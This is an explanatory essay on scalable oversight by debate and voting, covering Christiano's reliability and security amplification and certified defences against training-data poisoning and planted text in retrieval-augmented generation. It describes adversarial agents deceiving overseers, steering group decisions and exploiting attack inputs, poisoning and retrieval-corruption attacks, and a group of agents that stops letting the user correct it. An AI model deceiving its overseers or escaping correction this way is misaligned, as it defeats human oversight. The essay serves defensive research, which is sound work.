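Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to check the answer itself, and not only the computation behind it. Two AI models argue for different answers before a weaker judge, who may be a person. They might disagree, for example, about whether hundreds of pages of company records show a violation of the law. Each challenges the other's claims until the dispute concerns a single page, which the judge can read. The judge acts as the referee, with a human judgment in place of the machine step. In theory, a judge with limited time can use debate to settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them takes extremely long.

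Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two equally capable models, one of them truthful. In refereed delegation, a server is honest if it runs the given program, and comparing states always leads to the faulty step. A truthful debater has no such procedure for finding an error. Its opponent can make an argument so intricate that the truthful model cannot find the flaw, even if it knows the conclusion is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a different form of debate to address it.

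The judge can also be a weak point. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and over 40 experiments with language models as judges, on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped the human judges correct their mistakes. Weaker language models showed no comparable improvement in most settings, and in some they became less accurate.

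Chen and colleagues propose a method that needs only one model, which need not be truthful. It works for tasks whose outcome stays the same when a small fraction of the underlying human judgments change. To defend a false outcome, the model must falsify more than that fraction, and random spot checks can expose it. If it has to falsify a tenth of the judgments, 44 random checks have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. To make tasks robust to such changes, they suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

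Majority answers do not help much when a single detail decides the outcome. A contract with 100 clauses may be unacceptable because of one clause. If several people judge every clause, the model only has to falsify just over half of the answers about the bad one, or roughly one in 200 of all the answers. It then takes about 920 checks to have a 99 percent chance of finding a false answer, far more than the 100 needed to read each clause once.

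*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes the single-model method more efficient by restoring the model to a saved state before each question. The model's answer then cannot depend on the other questions, which also removes the memory problem that limits self-correcting programs. In tests on computations that used up to 67 million judgments by an image classifier, the verifier typically had to check only about 76 of them. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the reset does not erase.

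These proofs concern how a judge can check an answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) criticises the existing theory for leaving out how training would teach a model to answer correctly.

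## 2016–2019: when the faulty copy is an adversarial agent

A dishonest model in a debate can give a wrong answer, argue with its opponent and try to persuade the judge. The formula for three copies assumes that a bad copy can only vote. In October 2016, Paul Christiano considered what remains of the quadratic gain when the copies are intelligent agents that talk before they vote and one of them may be trying to cause harm.

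Christiano named the problem reliability amplification. *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018) collects his posts on this and related problems, and the 2016 post was republished there in early 2019. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast, Christiano completed a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team.

A policy here is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes, such as a person or a trained model. A policy is ε-close to an aligned one if the probability of any event, such as a harmful action, differs by at most ε between the two. Christiano treats such a policy as a mixture in which each agent drawn is aligned with probability 1 − ε and adversarial with probability ε. This worst-case assumption also covers accidents, since a malfunctioning agent can do no more harm than one that deliberately picks the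 most harmful behaviour.

The task is to use many copies of this policy to build a new one of similar ability that fails with probability much smaller than ε. The new policy may be far slower, perhaps taking a day to respond.

### Why a small error rate does not stay small

Christiano wanted to build strong agents out of weak ones. In what he calls capability amplification, many fast, weak agents divide up a hard task and together form a slower, stronger agent. Developers can then train a new fast model to imitate the group, build another group from copies of that model, and repeat.

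The trouble is that a single bad decision can spoil the group's work. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, explains this with ten decisions that are each bad with probability 1 percent. If any bad decision ruins the result, the result is bad with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096

The next group starts with agents that fail almost 10 percent of the time. The table continues the example for three rounds of ten decisions each and compares doing nothing with two ways of reducing the error before each round.

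| Rounds completed | No reduction | Error halved before each round | Error reduced to about 3ε² before each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 4.9% | 0.30% |
| 2 | 63% | 22% | 0.027% |
| 3 | 99.996% | 69% | 0.0002% |

Halving the error only delays the collapse. With the full quadratic gain, the group becomes more reliable in each round, because the gain grows as ε shrinks while combining ten decisions still multiplies the error by ten. This works only if the starting error is below about 3.5 percent, since above that the quadratic gain is too small to offset the tenfold increase.

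Reliability also reduces capability, since agents that check each other have less time for the task. The quadratic reduction in error can outweigh this loss if ε is small enough. Suppose it takes three rounds of capability amplification to recover the capability lost to one vote. Those rounds multiply the error by about 1,000. Voting then turns 1,000ε into 3 × (1,000ε)², which is less than the original ε if ε is below about one in three million.

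Christiano regarded the quadratic gain as the best case and thought a reduction by some constant factor R more likely. Let one reliability step divide the error by R and reduce capability by Δ, and let one capability step multiply the error by R′ and increase capability by Δ′. With r reliability steps for every capability step, the error falls if r is greater than log R′/log R, and capability rises if r is less than Δ′/Δ. Both can happen only if

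Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R

If R′ is 10 and R is 2, for example, each capability step needs more than 3.3 reliability steps, so it must add more than 3.3 times as much capability as one reliability step removes. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but far from certain, that some procedure would meet this condition. He also expected that the error could not fall below a limit set by the reliability of the humans who start the process and of the training method.

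The need for a vote depends partly on how the new model learns. A model that imitates a group with a 1 percent error rate learns to make those errors too. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model to find the action with the highest average score. If scores run from 0 to 1, an overseer who fails 1 percent of the time can raise the average score of a terrible action by at most 0.01, so the model should still avoid it. Christiano called this a built-in form of reliability amplification. It works fully only if the model finds the best action almost exactly. Otherwise, the model may still choose bad actions often enough to matter once many decisions are combined.

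### Three agents talk and then vote

Christiano's method draws three agents from the mixture. They talk for a while and each proposes an action. They then hold an approval vote, in which each agent may approve any number of the three proposals, and the system chooses at random among the proposals with the most approvals. The result depends on how many of the three are adversaries:

- **None**, with probability (1 − ε)³. All three agents are aligned, and so is the action they choose.
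- **One**, with probability 3ε(1 − ε)², or about 3ε.
- **Two or three**, with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. Adversaries are in the majority, and Christiano counts these cases as lost.

With one adversary, the two aligned agents may propose different actions, unlike the two good copies in a yes/no vote. If the group then picked one of the three proposals at random, it would pick the adversary's a third of the time. A third of 3ε is ε, so three agents would fail as often as one.

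Christiano hoped that aligned agents could recognise each other, or good actions, more often than by chance. Suppose two aligned agents, A and B, always approve each other's proposals, and the adversary, C, approves only its own.

| Who approves C's proposal | Approvals for the proposals of A, B and C | Chance that C's proposal wins |
|---|---|---|
| C alone | 2, 2, 1 | 0 |
| C and one aligned agent | 2, 2, 2 | 1/3 |
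| All three agents | 2, 2, 3 | 1 |

The adversary therefore can't get its own proposal through without deceiving at least one aligned agent. If A and B cannot judge proposals at all and approve only their own, every proposal gets one approval, and the adversary's is again chosen a third of the time.

Christiano added this approval vote to ALBA, his software implementation of the wider scheme. He then moved the issue in ALBA's list of known problems from the "will fail" category to the one for problems that need improvement.

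### How often a lone adversary may succeed

Christiano did not turn the single-adversary case into a formula, but a short calculation, which is not his, shows what the method requires. Let s be the probability that a lone adversary among the three makes the group do something harmful, by whatever means. The group then fails with probability

3ε(1 − ε)²s + 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 3εs + 3ε² for small ε

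A single agent fails with probability ε. The group does better only if s is less than (1 − 2ε)/(3(1 − ε)), which is slightly under one third.

| Success rate of a lone adversary (s) | Group's error at ε = 0.01 | Effect of voting | Group's error at ε = 0.0001 | Effect of voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000298 | 34 times smaller | 0.00000003 | 3,333 times smaller |
| 0.01 | 0.00059 | 17 times smaller | 0.000003 | 33 times smaller |
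| 0.1 | 0.0032 | 3.1 times smaller | 0.00003 | 3.3 times smaller |
| 1/3 | 0.0101 | 1% larger | 0.0001 | almost none |
| 1 | 0.0297 | 3 times larger | 0.0003 | 3 times larger |

Voting keeps its quadratic gain only if s is at most about ε. For larger s, the linear term 3εs dominates, and voting cannot reduce the error by more than a factor of 1/(3s). Common-cause failures limit voting in the same way, but here the copies fail independently, and the limit comes from a single bad copy's effect on the others.

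For the approval vote, s depends on how easily the adversary deceives the other agents. Suppose each aligned agent wrongly approves the adversary's proposal with probability f, independently of the other. From the previous table, s is then f² + 2f(1 − f)/3, which is below one third if f is less than 0.41. If the same argument always deceives both agents or neither, s equals f, so f has to be below one third. Voting can therefore still help when aligned agents are deceived fairly often, but the error rate comes close to 3ε² only if they are almost never deceived.

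Christiano pointed out that a small gain can grow if the group repeats the procedure. If the votes are nested and s is 0.1 at every level, three levels reduce an error rate of 0.01 to about 0.0003. That takes 27 agents, whereas an ordinary yes/no vote with a sound voter reaches the same error rate with three copies.

In *Universality and security amplification*, a follow-up to the original posts, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. He wants a group of copies that would want this on only one day in a billion. By the formula above, three copies could achieve that only if a lone saboteur succeeded less than about once in 3,000 attempts. Christiano had no data for estimating that success rate when he first proposed the vote, and experiments with language-model agents came years later.

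### When good answers do not match

Christiano lists three differences between his method and ordinary redundant computation. The first is that many tasks have no unique right answer. Working computers that multiply the same numbers return the same product, but two good assistants who draft a reply to the same letter will write different, acceptable replies, so a voter that looks for matching texts will find none.

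Christiano gives an example in which this makes improvement impossible. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one of the hundred at random. A single agent is then wrong 1 percent of the time. If the agents with good answers cannot coordinate on one of them, the bad answer appears as often as each good one, so agreement between agents is no evidence that an answer is good. The group therefore picks the bad answer 1 percent of the time, however many agents take part.

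Voting can become harmful when there are many different good answers. If 990 good answers are equally likely and the bad one still has a probability of 1 percent, the bad answer is ten times as likely as any single good one. A rule that collects ten thousand answers and accepts the most frequent would then almost always choose the bad one. Two-of-n voting, by contrast, relied on there being a single right answer, with wrong answers scattered over many possibilities.

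The agents therefore need to settle on one of the good answers, which is why Christiano lets them talk and judge each other's proposals. Judging proposals is less demanding than producing matching ones, because an agent may recognise a good answer that it would never have written itself. But the conversation also exposes the agents to the adversary's arguments before they decide, whereas the copies in an ordinary vote can work without communicating.

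### An adversary more capable than the others

Christiano's second difference is that a more persuasive agent has more influence in a discussion, whereas an ordinary vote gives a clever faulty copy no more weight than a stupid one. He therefore assumes that all the agents have roughly equal abilities, and thinks that any method would need this assumption. His extreme case is a mixture that usually produces a friendly human and occasionally a malicious superintelligence. If two humans deliberate with one superintelligence, they will probably end up doing what it wants.

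Even if the aligned agents reject every harmful proposal, the adversary can still choose between the two good ones. Suppose each aligned proposal has a 1 percent chance of containing a dangerous flaw that its author overlooked. If both get two approvals, a random choice between them is flawed 1 percent of the time. An adversary that can spot such flaws approves a flawed proposal whenever there is one, which raises the chance of choosing a flawed proposal to 1 − 0.99², or about 2 percent.

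The others can counter this by comparing the two proposals themselves and choosing the better one if the adversary is no cleverer than they are, but a much cleverer adversary can favour failures too subtle for them to foresee. The figures in this example are low because they cover only the effect of the adversary breaking ties. During the conversation it can also suggest ideas, withhold information and steer the others towards proposals with hidden flaws, so the 1 percent itself may rise.

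This problem gets worse if the agents become more capable from round to round. An adversarial agent drawn from a mixture of strong agents is itself strong, but so are the aligned agents, and the method can still work if their ability to detect hidden harm grows as fast as the adversary's ability to cause it. If detection falls behind, the method fails. Christiano's assumption of balanced abilities therefore has to hold for causing and detecting hidden harm, because two agents may be equally good at the task while one is much better at deception.

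### Less time to think

In ordinary redundancy, each copy does the same work it would do alone. Christiano's agents also have to explain and defend their own proposals and criticise the others', which leaves them less time to think about what to do if the time limit is fixed. An agent that spends half of its hour arguing has only 30 minutes to solve the task, so its own proposal may be worse.

Christiano did not know whether the group could make up for this loss. Good criticism might improve the final action by more than the lost half hour would have. But an adversary can deliberately waste time by raising objections that take far longer to refute than to make. This third difference causes the capability loss Δ in his condition for combining the two kinds of amplification. If arguments take up most of the available time, Δ is large, and the system may never become more capable, no matter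 how many rounds it goes through.

### Plans that only one agent knows

Most useful work takes more than one decision. The obvious extension, a new vote before each action, can fail because good actions often make sense only as part of a longer plan. In a chess game played by committee, one player may be preparing an attack, another a solid defence and the third an early exchange of queens. All three plans may be good, but if the committee votes on every move separately, it may play the first move of one plan and the second of another, and lose.

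The committee could instead adopt one player's plan and let that player continue it, but then the vote protects only the first move. If that player is the adversary, or makes a bad mistake later, the other two cannot take over because they do not know the reasoning behind the plan. The group is therefore about as reliable as a single agent.

Replicated computers avoid this difficulty because they are all in the same state, so any working copy can continue where another stopped. Christiano's agents would have to create such a shared state themselves. He requires that for any private plan one agent could form, the group can develop a shared plan that serves the same purpose and that every member can follow. If one agent then fails, the others can carry on. It would also be enough for any two agents to share a plan, provided the third could settle any later disagreement between them.

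For chess, the players could write down their strategy and discuss it until all three understood it. This may not work as well for skills that people cannot explain. An experienced negotiator may sense that the other side is about to give in without knowing how to explain why to a colleague, and a plan that depends on such a feeling is hard to share. Writing everything down also takes more time away from the task, and the adversary is one of the writers.

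### Identical copies and inputs that always cause failure

In the comments on the post, one reader asked whether the method relied on independent results, since combining three identical agents gains nothing. Christiano agreed. In his definition, an aligned policy has to behave well on every input, so whether an agent is adversarial depends only on the random draw. On any given input, each draw fails with probability at most ε, and the problem is set up so that three separate draws fail independently.

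Whether real systems satisfy this definition depends on where the randomness comes from. If a trained model sometimes behaves badly because its outputs involve chance, three runs of the model are three separate draws. But if ε is the probability that training produces an adversarial model, all copies are aligned or adversarial together, and a vote among them does not reduce that probability. Three separate draws would then require three training runs, the most expensive part of the work. Even these would not be independent if the same flaw in the data or the training method tended to produce adversarial models.

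Another commenter pointed out that the method makes things worse on questions where an agent is very likely to fail, just as an ordinary vote does on inputs where ε exceeds one half. The commenter also wondered why an agent would become harmful at random, whatever the input, since one would expect harmful behaviour to be a response to something in particular. If the agents handled only questions so simple that they always behaved well, a vote would have no failures to remove.

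In a later discussion, Christiano argued that a trained model's internal randomness would probably give it some chance of behaving badly on any given input, so developers would need to combine several runs anyway. A critic in the same exchange doubted that this would help much. Dividing a big task into small decisions and voting on each protects against a few unrelated errors, but an AI that has learned a mistaken model of the world will probably make many related errors at once.

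Christiano proposed a second procedure for failures that depend on the input. *Universality and security amplification* describes a clever argument that could persuade a copy of him to sabotage the group's work. If ten copies see the same argument, all ten become saboteurs, and none are left to outvote them. He calls such an input an attack.

### Making bad inputs harder to find

Security amplification is the problem of combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of its members. Christiano measures security by how difficult it is to find an input on which a policy behaves badly. This is more useful than measuring the proportion of bad inputs, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Each round of amplification should multiply the difficulty. Doubling it in every round makes an attack about a million times harder after 20 rounds, while adding the original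 difficulty in every round makes it only 21 times harder.

The bad inputs he has in mind can lead a person to a terrible judgment through a trick, a threat or a fault in the software that displays the question. A model trained to imitate that person will probably inherit the weakness. Security amplification is meant to remove inherited weaknesses. It does not remove weaknesses that the training process introduces, which need other remedies.

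Christiano would have been satisfied if the group could withstand attackers no smarter than the best AI that anyone could build with the available computing power, since a much smarter one might always find a way in. A critic replied that this did not make the task easier, because testers can fix only the weaknesses they find, and a slightly smarter attacker may find others.

Christiano proposed meta-execution, a method in which no agent sees the whole input. The method divides the input among many messages, each containing a short text and pointers to other messages or to agents. An agent reads one message and can then follow a pointer to another message, create a new agent, ask an agent a question, or return an answer. The first agent receives a budget of perhaps a billion operations and passes part of it on with each question, so the process has to end.

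His main example is an agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Neither the agent nor its designers know about this weakness. An attacker who does know can defeat the agent with a single sentence, and can defeat a vote among any number of its copies with the same sentence. Under meta-execution, the group would handle the sentence as follows:

- The first agent learns only that the input is a string whose characters are stored elsewhere.
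- Agents split the string into words. A separate copy reads each word and answers questions about that word alone.
- Other agents assemble the meaning from pointers. One message records that something lacks a certain property, another that the property is performing some activity, and a third identifies the activity.

The group can now reason about a person who is not playing solitaire even though no agent has read the three words together. The attacker has to find an input that leads the agents to write the phrase themselves, and the agents can make this harder by varying their wording at random. The phrase may still turn up by accident in a long computation, but it then appears at random in one copy and not in the others, and a vote can correct that kind of failure. Christiano therefore relied on both procedures. Security amplification would turn failures that an attacker can trigger at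 will into rare random ones, and reliability amplification would reduce those further.

This defence works only against unusual phrases. It couldn't protect an agent that failed on the words "one more", because those words are so common. Reading every message word by word would also be very slow, so Christiano suggested working in stages. One round of security amplification breaks messages into sentences, and the next makes sentences safer to handle by breaking them into words.

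### Attacks that do not break into pieces

A bad argument is harder to break down than a phrase, because even after splitting it into words, some agent eventually has to judge whether the conclusion follows. The group can instead ask about each step separately, then examine a summary of how it reached its verdict. If a step is misleading, the group can break it down further in another round.

The remaining danger is an argument that the agents find convincing at every level, from the argument itself to a summary of their reasoning, a summary of that summary, and so on. An attacker would need only one such argument, however many rounds of security amplification the group went through. Christiano found it hard to think of a plainly wrong argument with this property, and was not sure that one would count as an attack at all.

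Some judgments are intuitions that people cannot explain or break into parts. To protect these, the group can ask the same question in many randomly altered versions and treat each answer as one piece of evidence. Self-correcting programs also use random inputs, but they have a formula that computes the exact answer from the results. Intuitions have no such formula, so the group will be wrong if the intuition is wrong in every version.

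Breaking a question into smaller ones helps only if the smaller ones are simpler. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano defines the complexity of a question Q as −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that a random process produces Q. Half the time, the process generates a question and takes one of the smaller questions that arise in answering it. A small question that many larger ones share is therefore likely to appear, so its complexity is low. For example, "When did this happen?" helps in deciding both whether an event caused the Great Depression and whether it followed from the Spanish flu. If each question leads to 16 smaller ones, a smaller question is simpler than its source as long as nobody could guess the source from it with a probability above 1/32.

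If questions below some level of complexity are always safe, and agents can break every question above that level into simpler ones, then no agent ever sees a question complex enough to be an attack. Christiano was sure that his definition was not the right one, but it suggested a test. Ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds could produce about two million a year. He expected people actively looking for attacks to find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so they could feasibly check the equivalent of a hundred million random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that a hundred million random questions would contain no attack on a careful person, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions.

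Dividing the work this way makes the group lose any skill that cannot be broken into small parts. Wei Dai, one of Christiano's regular critics, gave the example of translation. A person who speaks French and English well can translate a sentence without being able to explain how. If no agent may read the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the group may only be able to look words up in a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss. He hoped that very simple agents could still carry out any kind of reasoning if there were enough of them, and could learn skills such as French from outside sources.

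### What became of both ideas

Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his whole approach was doomed. One response bore closely on the purpose of meta-execution, arguing that the system of messages and pointers is Turing complete, meaning that it can run any program. Restricting what each agent sees protects the individual agents, but a suitable input might still make the group run a harmful program through steps that each look innocent.

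Christiano saw that a group of well-behaved agents can still behave badly. One agent might ask what the user wants, and another might ask which action would best achieve it. Both questions are reasonable, but together they can produce a system that pursues its own idea of the user's wishes and no longer lets the user correct it. There is no adversarial agent to outvote here, because every agent did its part honestly. Christiano considered it an open theoretical problem to identify which combinations of steps cause this.

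Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the risks of advanced AI, makes a broader objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He could not find one consistent set of assumptions under which the whole scheme would work, and Christiano's answers to individual objections seemed to him to make other difficulties worse. The requirements of the vote give this concern some support, because the discussion that helps aligned agents agree also exposes them to the adversary and leaves them less time to think.

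OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) presents the wider scheme, in which people show a model how to divide a task into simpler ones. It describes the idea as in a very early stage, with experiments only on simple algorithmic tasks. Success on such tasks is weak evidence about adversarial agents, because a problem such as sorting has one right answer and leaves little room for persuasion.

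Christiano later added a note to his post on security amplification, saying that he still found the basic approach plausible but had concluded that meta-execution could not work on its own. Years later, a reader searched LessWrong for either term and found only one passing reference from the previous three years. Another reader replied that such schemes sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that the bureaucracy might still behave badly. Reliability amplification has lasted somewhat better as a teaching example, and CeSIA presents it alongside capability amplification.

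## 2019–2026: voting against poisoned data and planted text

In Christiano's groups, a single adversary can influence every other agent because the agents talk before they vote. But a majority vote gives a guarantee against an attacker if the voters never communicate and each hostile item can reach only one of them. Researchers have built such votes to defend against data poisoning, where the attacker adds bad examples to a model's training data, and retrieval corruption, where the attacker plants text in the documents a model looks up before it answers.

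### One model for each part of the training data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divided the training data into k non-overlapping parts, trained a separate model on each, and had the models vote on each new input. A poisoned example lands in only one part, so it can corrupt only one model. The paper's guarantee holds even if a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of that model's vote.

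Suppose 250 models classify a photograph of a traffic sign. 151 vote for "stop", 60 for "no entry", and the other 39 for various other signs. The attacker does the most damage by moving votes from the winner to the runner-up, and each moved vote shortens the lead by two. After 45 poisoned examples the count is 106 to 105, and "stop" still wins. One more would reverse the result. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result survives

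floor((n₁ − n₂)/2)

poisoned examples, where "floor" means rounding down. Levine and Feizi number the classes and give ties to the lower number, so if the runner-up has the lower number, one vote comes off the lead before halving. With 151 votes against 60 this makes no difference. With 150 against 60 it lowers the guarantee from 45 to 44.

The attacker must not be able to influence which part other examples go into. If an example's part depended on its position in a list, inserting one new example at the top could move all the others and change every model. Levine and Feizi therefore choose the part from the example's own content. For images, they sum the pixel values and take the remainder after division by k. They also sort the examples and fix the random seeds, so that an unpoisoned part always produces the same model. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the old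 version is removed from one part and the new version may land in another.

The guarantee does not require the models to fail independently because, as in Byzantine protocols, it depends on the number of corrupted voters rather than on probabilities. But it only keeps the answer from changing. If 151 models make the same mistake without any attack, the guarantee protects that wrong answer as strongly as it would a correct one.

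### More voters, each with less to learn from

Because the models divide one dataset among themselves, extra voters add little training. In Levine and Feizi's tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, going from 50 models to 250 only doubled the total training time, from about 75 to 145 minutes on one processor. Accuracy falls, however, because each model trains on only a fraction of the data. Classifying each new input also requires running all k models.

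| Images | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned images tolerated on half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 74% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 36% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70.2% | 9 |
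| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 44.5% | none |

The last column gives the largest number of poisoned images at which the vote is still guaranteed to be right on half of the test images. Digits are so easy that a model trained on 20 examples is right half the time. The wrong votes are spread over nine other digits, so the vote of 3,000 such models is right 93 percent of the time. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are harder to classify. With 50 models, the guarantee covers nine poisoned images out of 50,000, and adding models lowers that number because the weaker models no longer give the winning label a large lead.

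With k models voting, no guarantee of this kind can exceed k/2 poisoned examples, since that many corrupted voters could overturn even a unanimous vote. If a model needs n examples to be accurate, N examples are enough for N/n models, which tolerate at most N/(2n) poisoned examples. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger guarantees with *Finite Aggregation*, which uses each example to train several models according to a fixed pattern. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

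The voting models can learn more if some of the data is trustworthy. Levine and Feizi also considered an attacker who can falsify labels but not images. In that case, all the models learn general visual features from the full set of unlabelled images, and each takes labels only from its own part of the data. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models trained this way were right on 89 percent of images, and on half of the images the vote tolerated 392 false labels. But because the models share these features, an attacker who could tamper with the images might corrupt every model at once.

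### Partition voting with language models

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended partition voting to models that write text. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A guarantee for the tenth token means little if the attacker can change the third, so a whole passage is no safer than its least protected token. The models also have to agree on each token before any of them can continue, which is slow. They could vote on whole phrases instead, but phrases with the same meaning and different wording may then split the vote.

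Most changes of wording do no harm, so Ghitu and Wicker separate two guarantees. Stability means the poisoned data cannot change the output at all. Validity is a weaker guarantee that the data cannot produce one particular harmful output, and it can hold against more poisoned examples. If the 151 and 60 votes are for two harmless words and a dangerous word has four, changing the winner takes 46 poisoned examples, while making the dangerous word win takes 74.

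Their largest test had an AI agent choose the right software tool for a request. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and used each part to fine-tune a copy of OLMo, a language model with one billion parameters. The copies' vote was correct 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model without fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5 percent of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. On a single processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, though running 500 processors in parallel would remove the delay. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the vote about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54 percent and the median number of examples an attacker would have to poison fell to at least 163.

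A guarantee of 249 is almost the maximum for 500 voters, so on at least half of the requests hardly any model voted for a wrong tool that an attacker could promote. The models probably agree so well partly because they all start from the same copy of OLMo. The guarantee does not cover poisoning of OLMo's original training data, which could give all 500 voters the same weakness and make their agreement worthless as evidence. It also does not cover attacks through the prompt, because all 500 models read the same one.

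The guarantees shrink quickly for longer answers. In another test, Ghitu and Wicker divided data on human preferences, which developers use to make models helpful and harmless, among 20 copies of a model. A simple vote guaranteed, on average, only about the first six tokens of a reply with one poisoned example, and less than one token with nine. Guarantees against a specific unsafe reply were longer, at 20 to 25 tokens with one poisoned example and eight or nine tokens with nine poisoned examples.

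Voting can still help when there are too many poisoned examples for the guarantee to apply. With 20 voters, the guarantee covers fewer than ten poisoned examples, but Ghitu and Wicker also tested a known attack that tampers with a tenth of the preference data. It succeeded up to 49 percent of the time against a single model and at most 6 percent against the vote. The guarantee assumes that poisoning gives an attacker full control of a model, which it rarely does in practice. An attack that succeeded more than half the time against single models might also have succeeded against the vote.

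### Answering from each document separately

Many AI systems search the web or a database before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can influence the answer by publishing a page, without touching the model or its training data. If one model reads all the retrieved passages together, a single planted passage can change the answer. Fasolino's *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) measures how often altered passages fooled an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in a fact-checking task. The rate was 0.4 percent with no altered passages, 36 percent with one, 54 percent with two and 72 percent with three.

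*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. All the answers come from the same model, but each planted passage affects only one of them. For multiple-choice questions, a majority vote decides. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and the attacker's page pushes out the lowest-ranked one. If the nine remaining genuine passages split six to three between two answers, the planted passage can only narrow the vote to six to four. The result is safe whenever the lead among the remaining genuine passages is larger than the number of planted ones.

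For free-form answers, RobustRAG has to count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as the same answer. It can collect the keywords from each answer, counting each keyword at most once per answer, and keep those that appear often enough. With ten answers, a keyword has to appear in at least two. The model then answers the question again using only the remaining keywords, without the passages. A false name that comes only from the planted passage has a count of one and is discarded. The attacker can still raise a keyword found in only one genuine answer to the threshold, so Xiang and colleagues check every combination of these borderline keywords to find the worst answer the attacker could cause.

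With the Mistral-7B model, RobustRAG answered 81 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly when there was no attack. It was guaranteed to answer 71 percent correctly whatever an attacker wrote in one of the ten passages. For questions with short free-form answers, it answered 71 percent correctly without an attack and was guaranteed to answer 38 percent correctly under one. The guaranteed figure is much lower because it covers every text an attacker could write. Against two known types of attack, RobustRAG answered 72 percent of the short-answer questions correctly, while the undefended system's accuracy fell to 5 and 16 percent.

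Answering from each passage separately took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as answering from all ten together. The increase is less than tenfold because each run reads only one passage. A bigger drawback is that no run can combine facts from different passages. Putting three passages in each group eased this problem but left fewer voters and weakened the guarantee.

The guarantee disappears when half of the passages are hostile, and often earlier, because many genuine passages do not contain the answer. If only two of the ten passages contain it, two planted pages can match their votes. Publishing a page costs little, so the defence relies on the search engine to keep an attacker from getting several pages into the top ten.

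### Keeping the documents that agree

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, tried to recover the quality that longer answers lose with keywords. Their system also starts with a separate answer from each document. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system looks for the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. The language model then reads all the documents in that set together to write a full answer.

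The table shows results for a three-billion-parameter Llama model given ten documents. In the attacked cases, one of the ten contained planted instructions. Accuracy is for short questions, and another language model scored the biographies from 0 to 100.

| System | Short questions, no attack | Short questions, lowest-ranked document planted | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, lowest-ranked document planted |
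|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents together | 64% | 13% | 73 | 19 |
| RobustRAG | 65% | 60% | 56 | 52 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 68% | 73 | 72 |

Shen and colleagues tested only small models and GPT-4o-mini, so the differences may not be the same for the strongest models of 2026.

The better answers come with a weaker guarantee, because the vote relies on a contradiction checker, a language-processing model that can make mistakes. If the checker never erred, the system would keep exactly the genuine documents as long as they were in the majority. Shen and colleagues prove that, with an imperfect checker, hostile documents are very unlikely to survive if they make up at most a fifth of a large enough collection and the checker's error rates are low. With eight genuine documents, for example, the checker would have to report false contradictions in fewer than one pair in 16. Its scores of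 about 91 percent on ordinary test sentences and 70 percent on deliberately difficult ones do not establish that it meets this condition. A planted document could also avoid contradicting the others by adding a false detail that none of them mentions.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) votes over overlapping groups of documents instead of single documents. In its standard test, the system retrieves eight texts, one of them poisoned, and draws many groups of three. If every group is equally likely, the poisoned text appears in three eighths of them, so most groups are clean. With two poisoned texts, 64 percent of the groups would contain at least one. Larger groups give the model more text to use, but each poisoned text then appears in a larger share of the groups.

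### Voting over noisy versions of one input

Voting can still provide a guarantee when every voter has to see the attacker's input, if the attacker can change that input only slightly. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) studied changes to a photograph that a person would hardly notice but that make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Its method makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the same classifier on every copy, and returns the most common answer. As in Blum and colleagues' self-correcting programs, the votes are independent because the user draws the random numbers.

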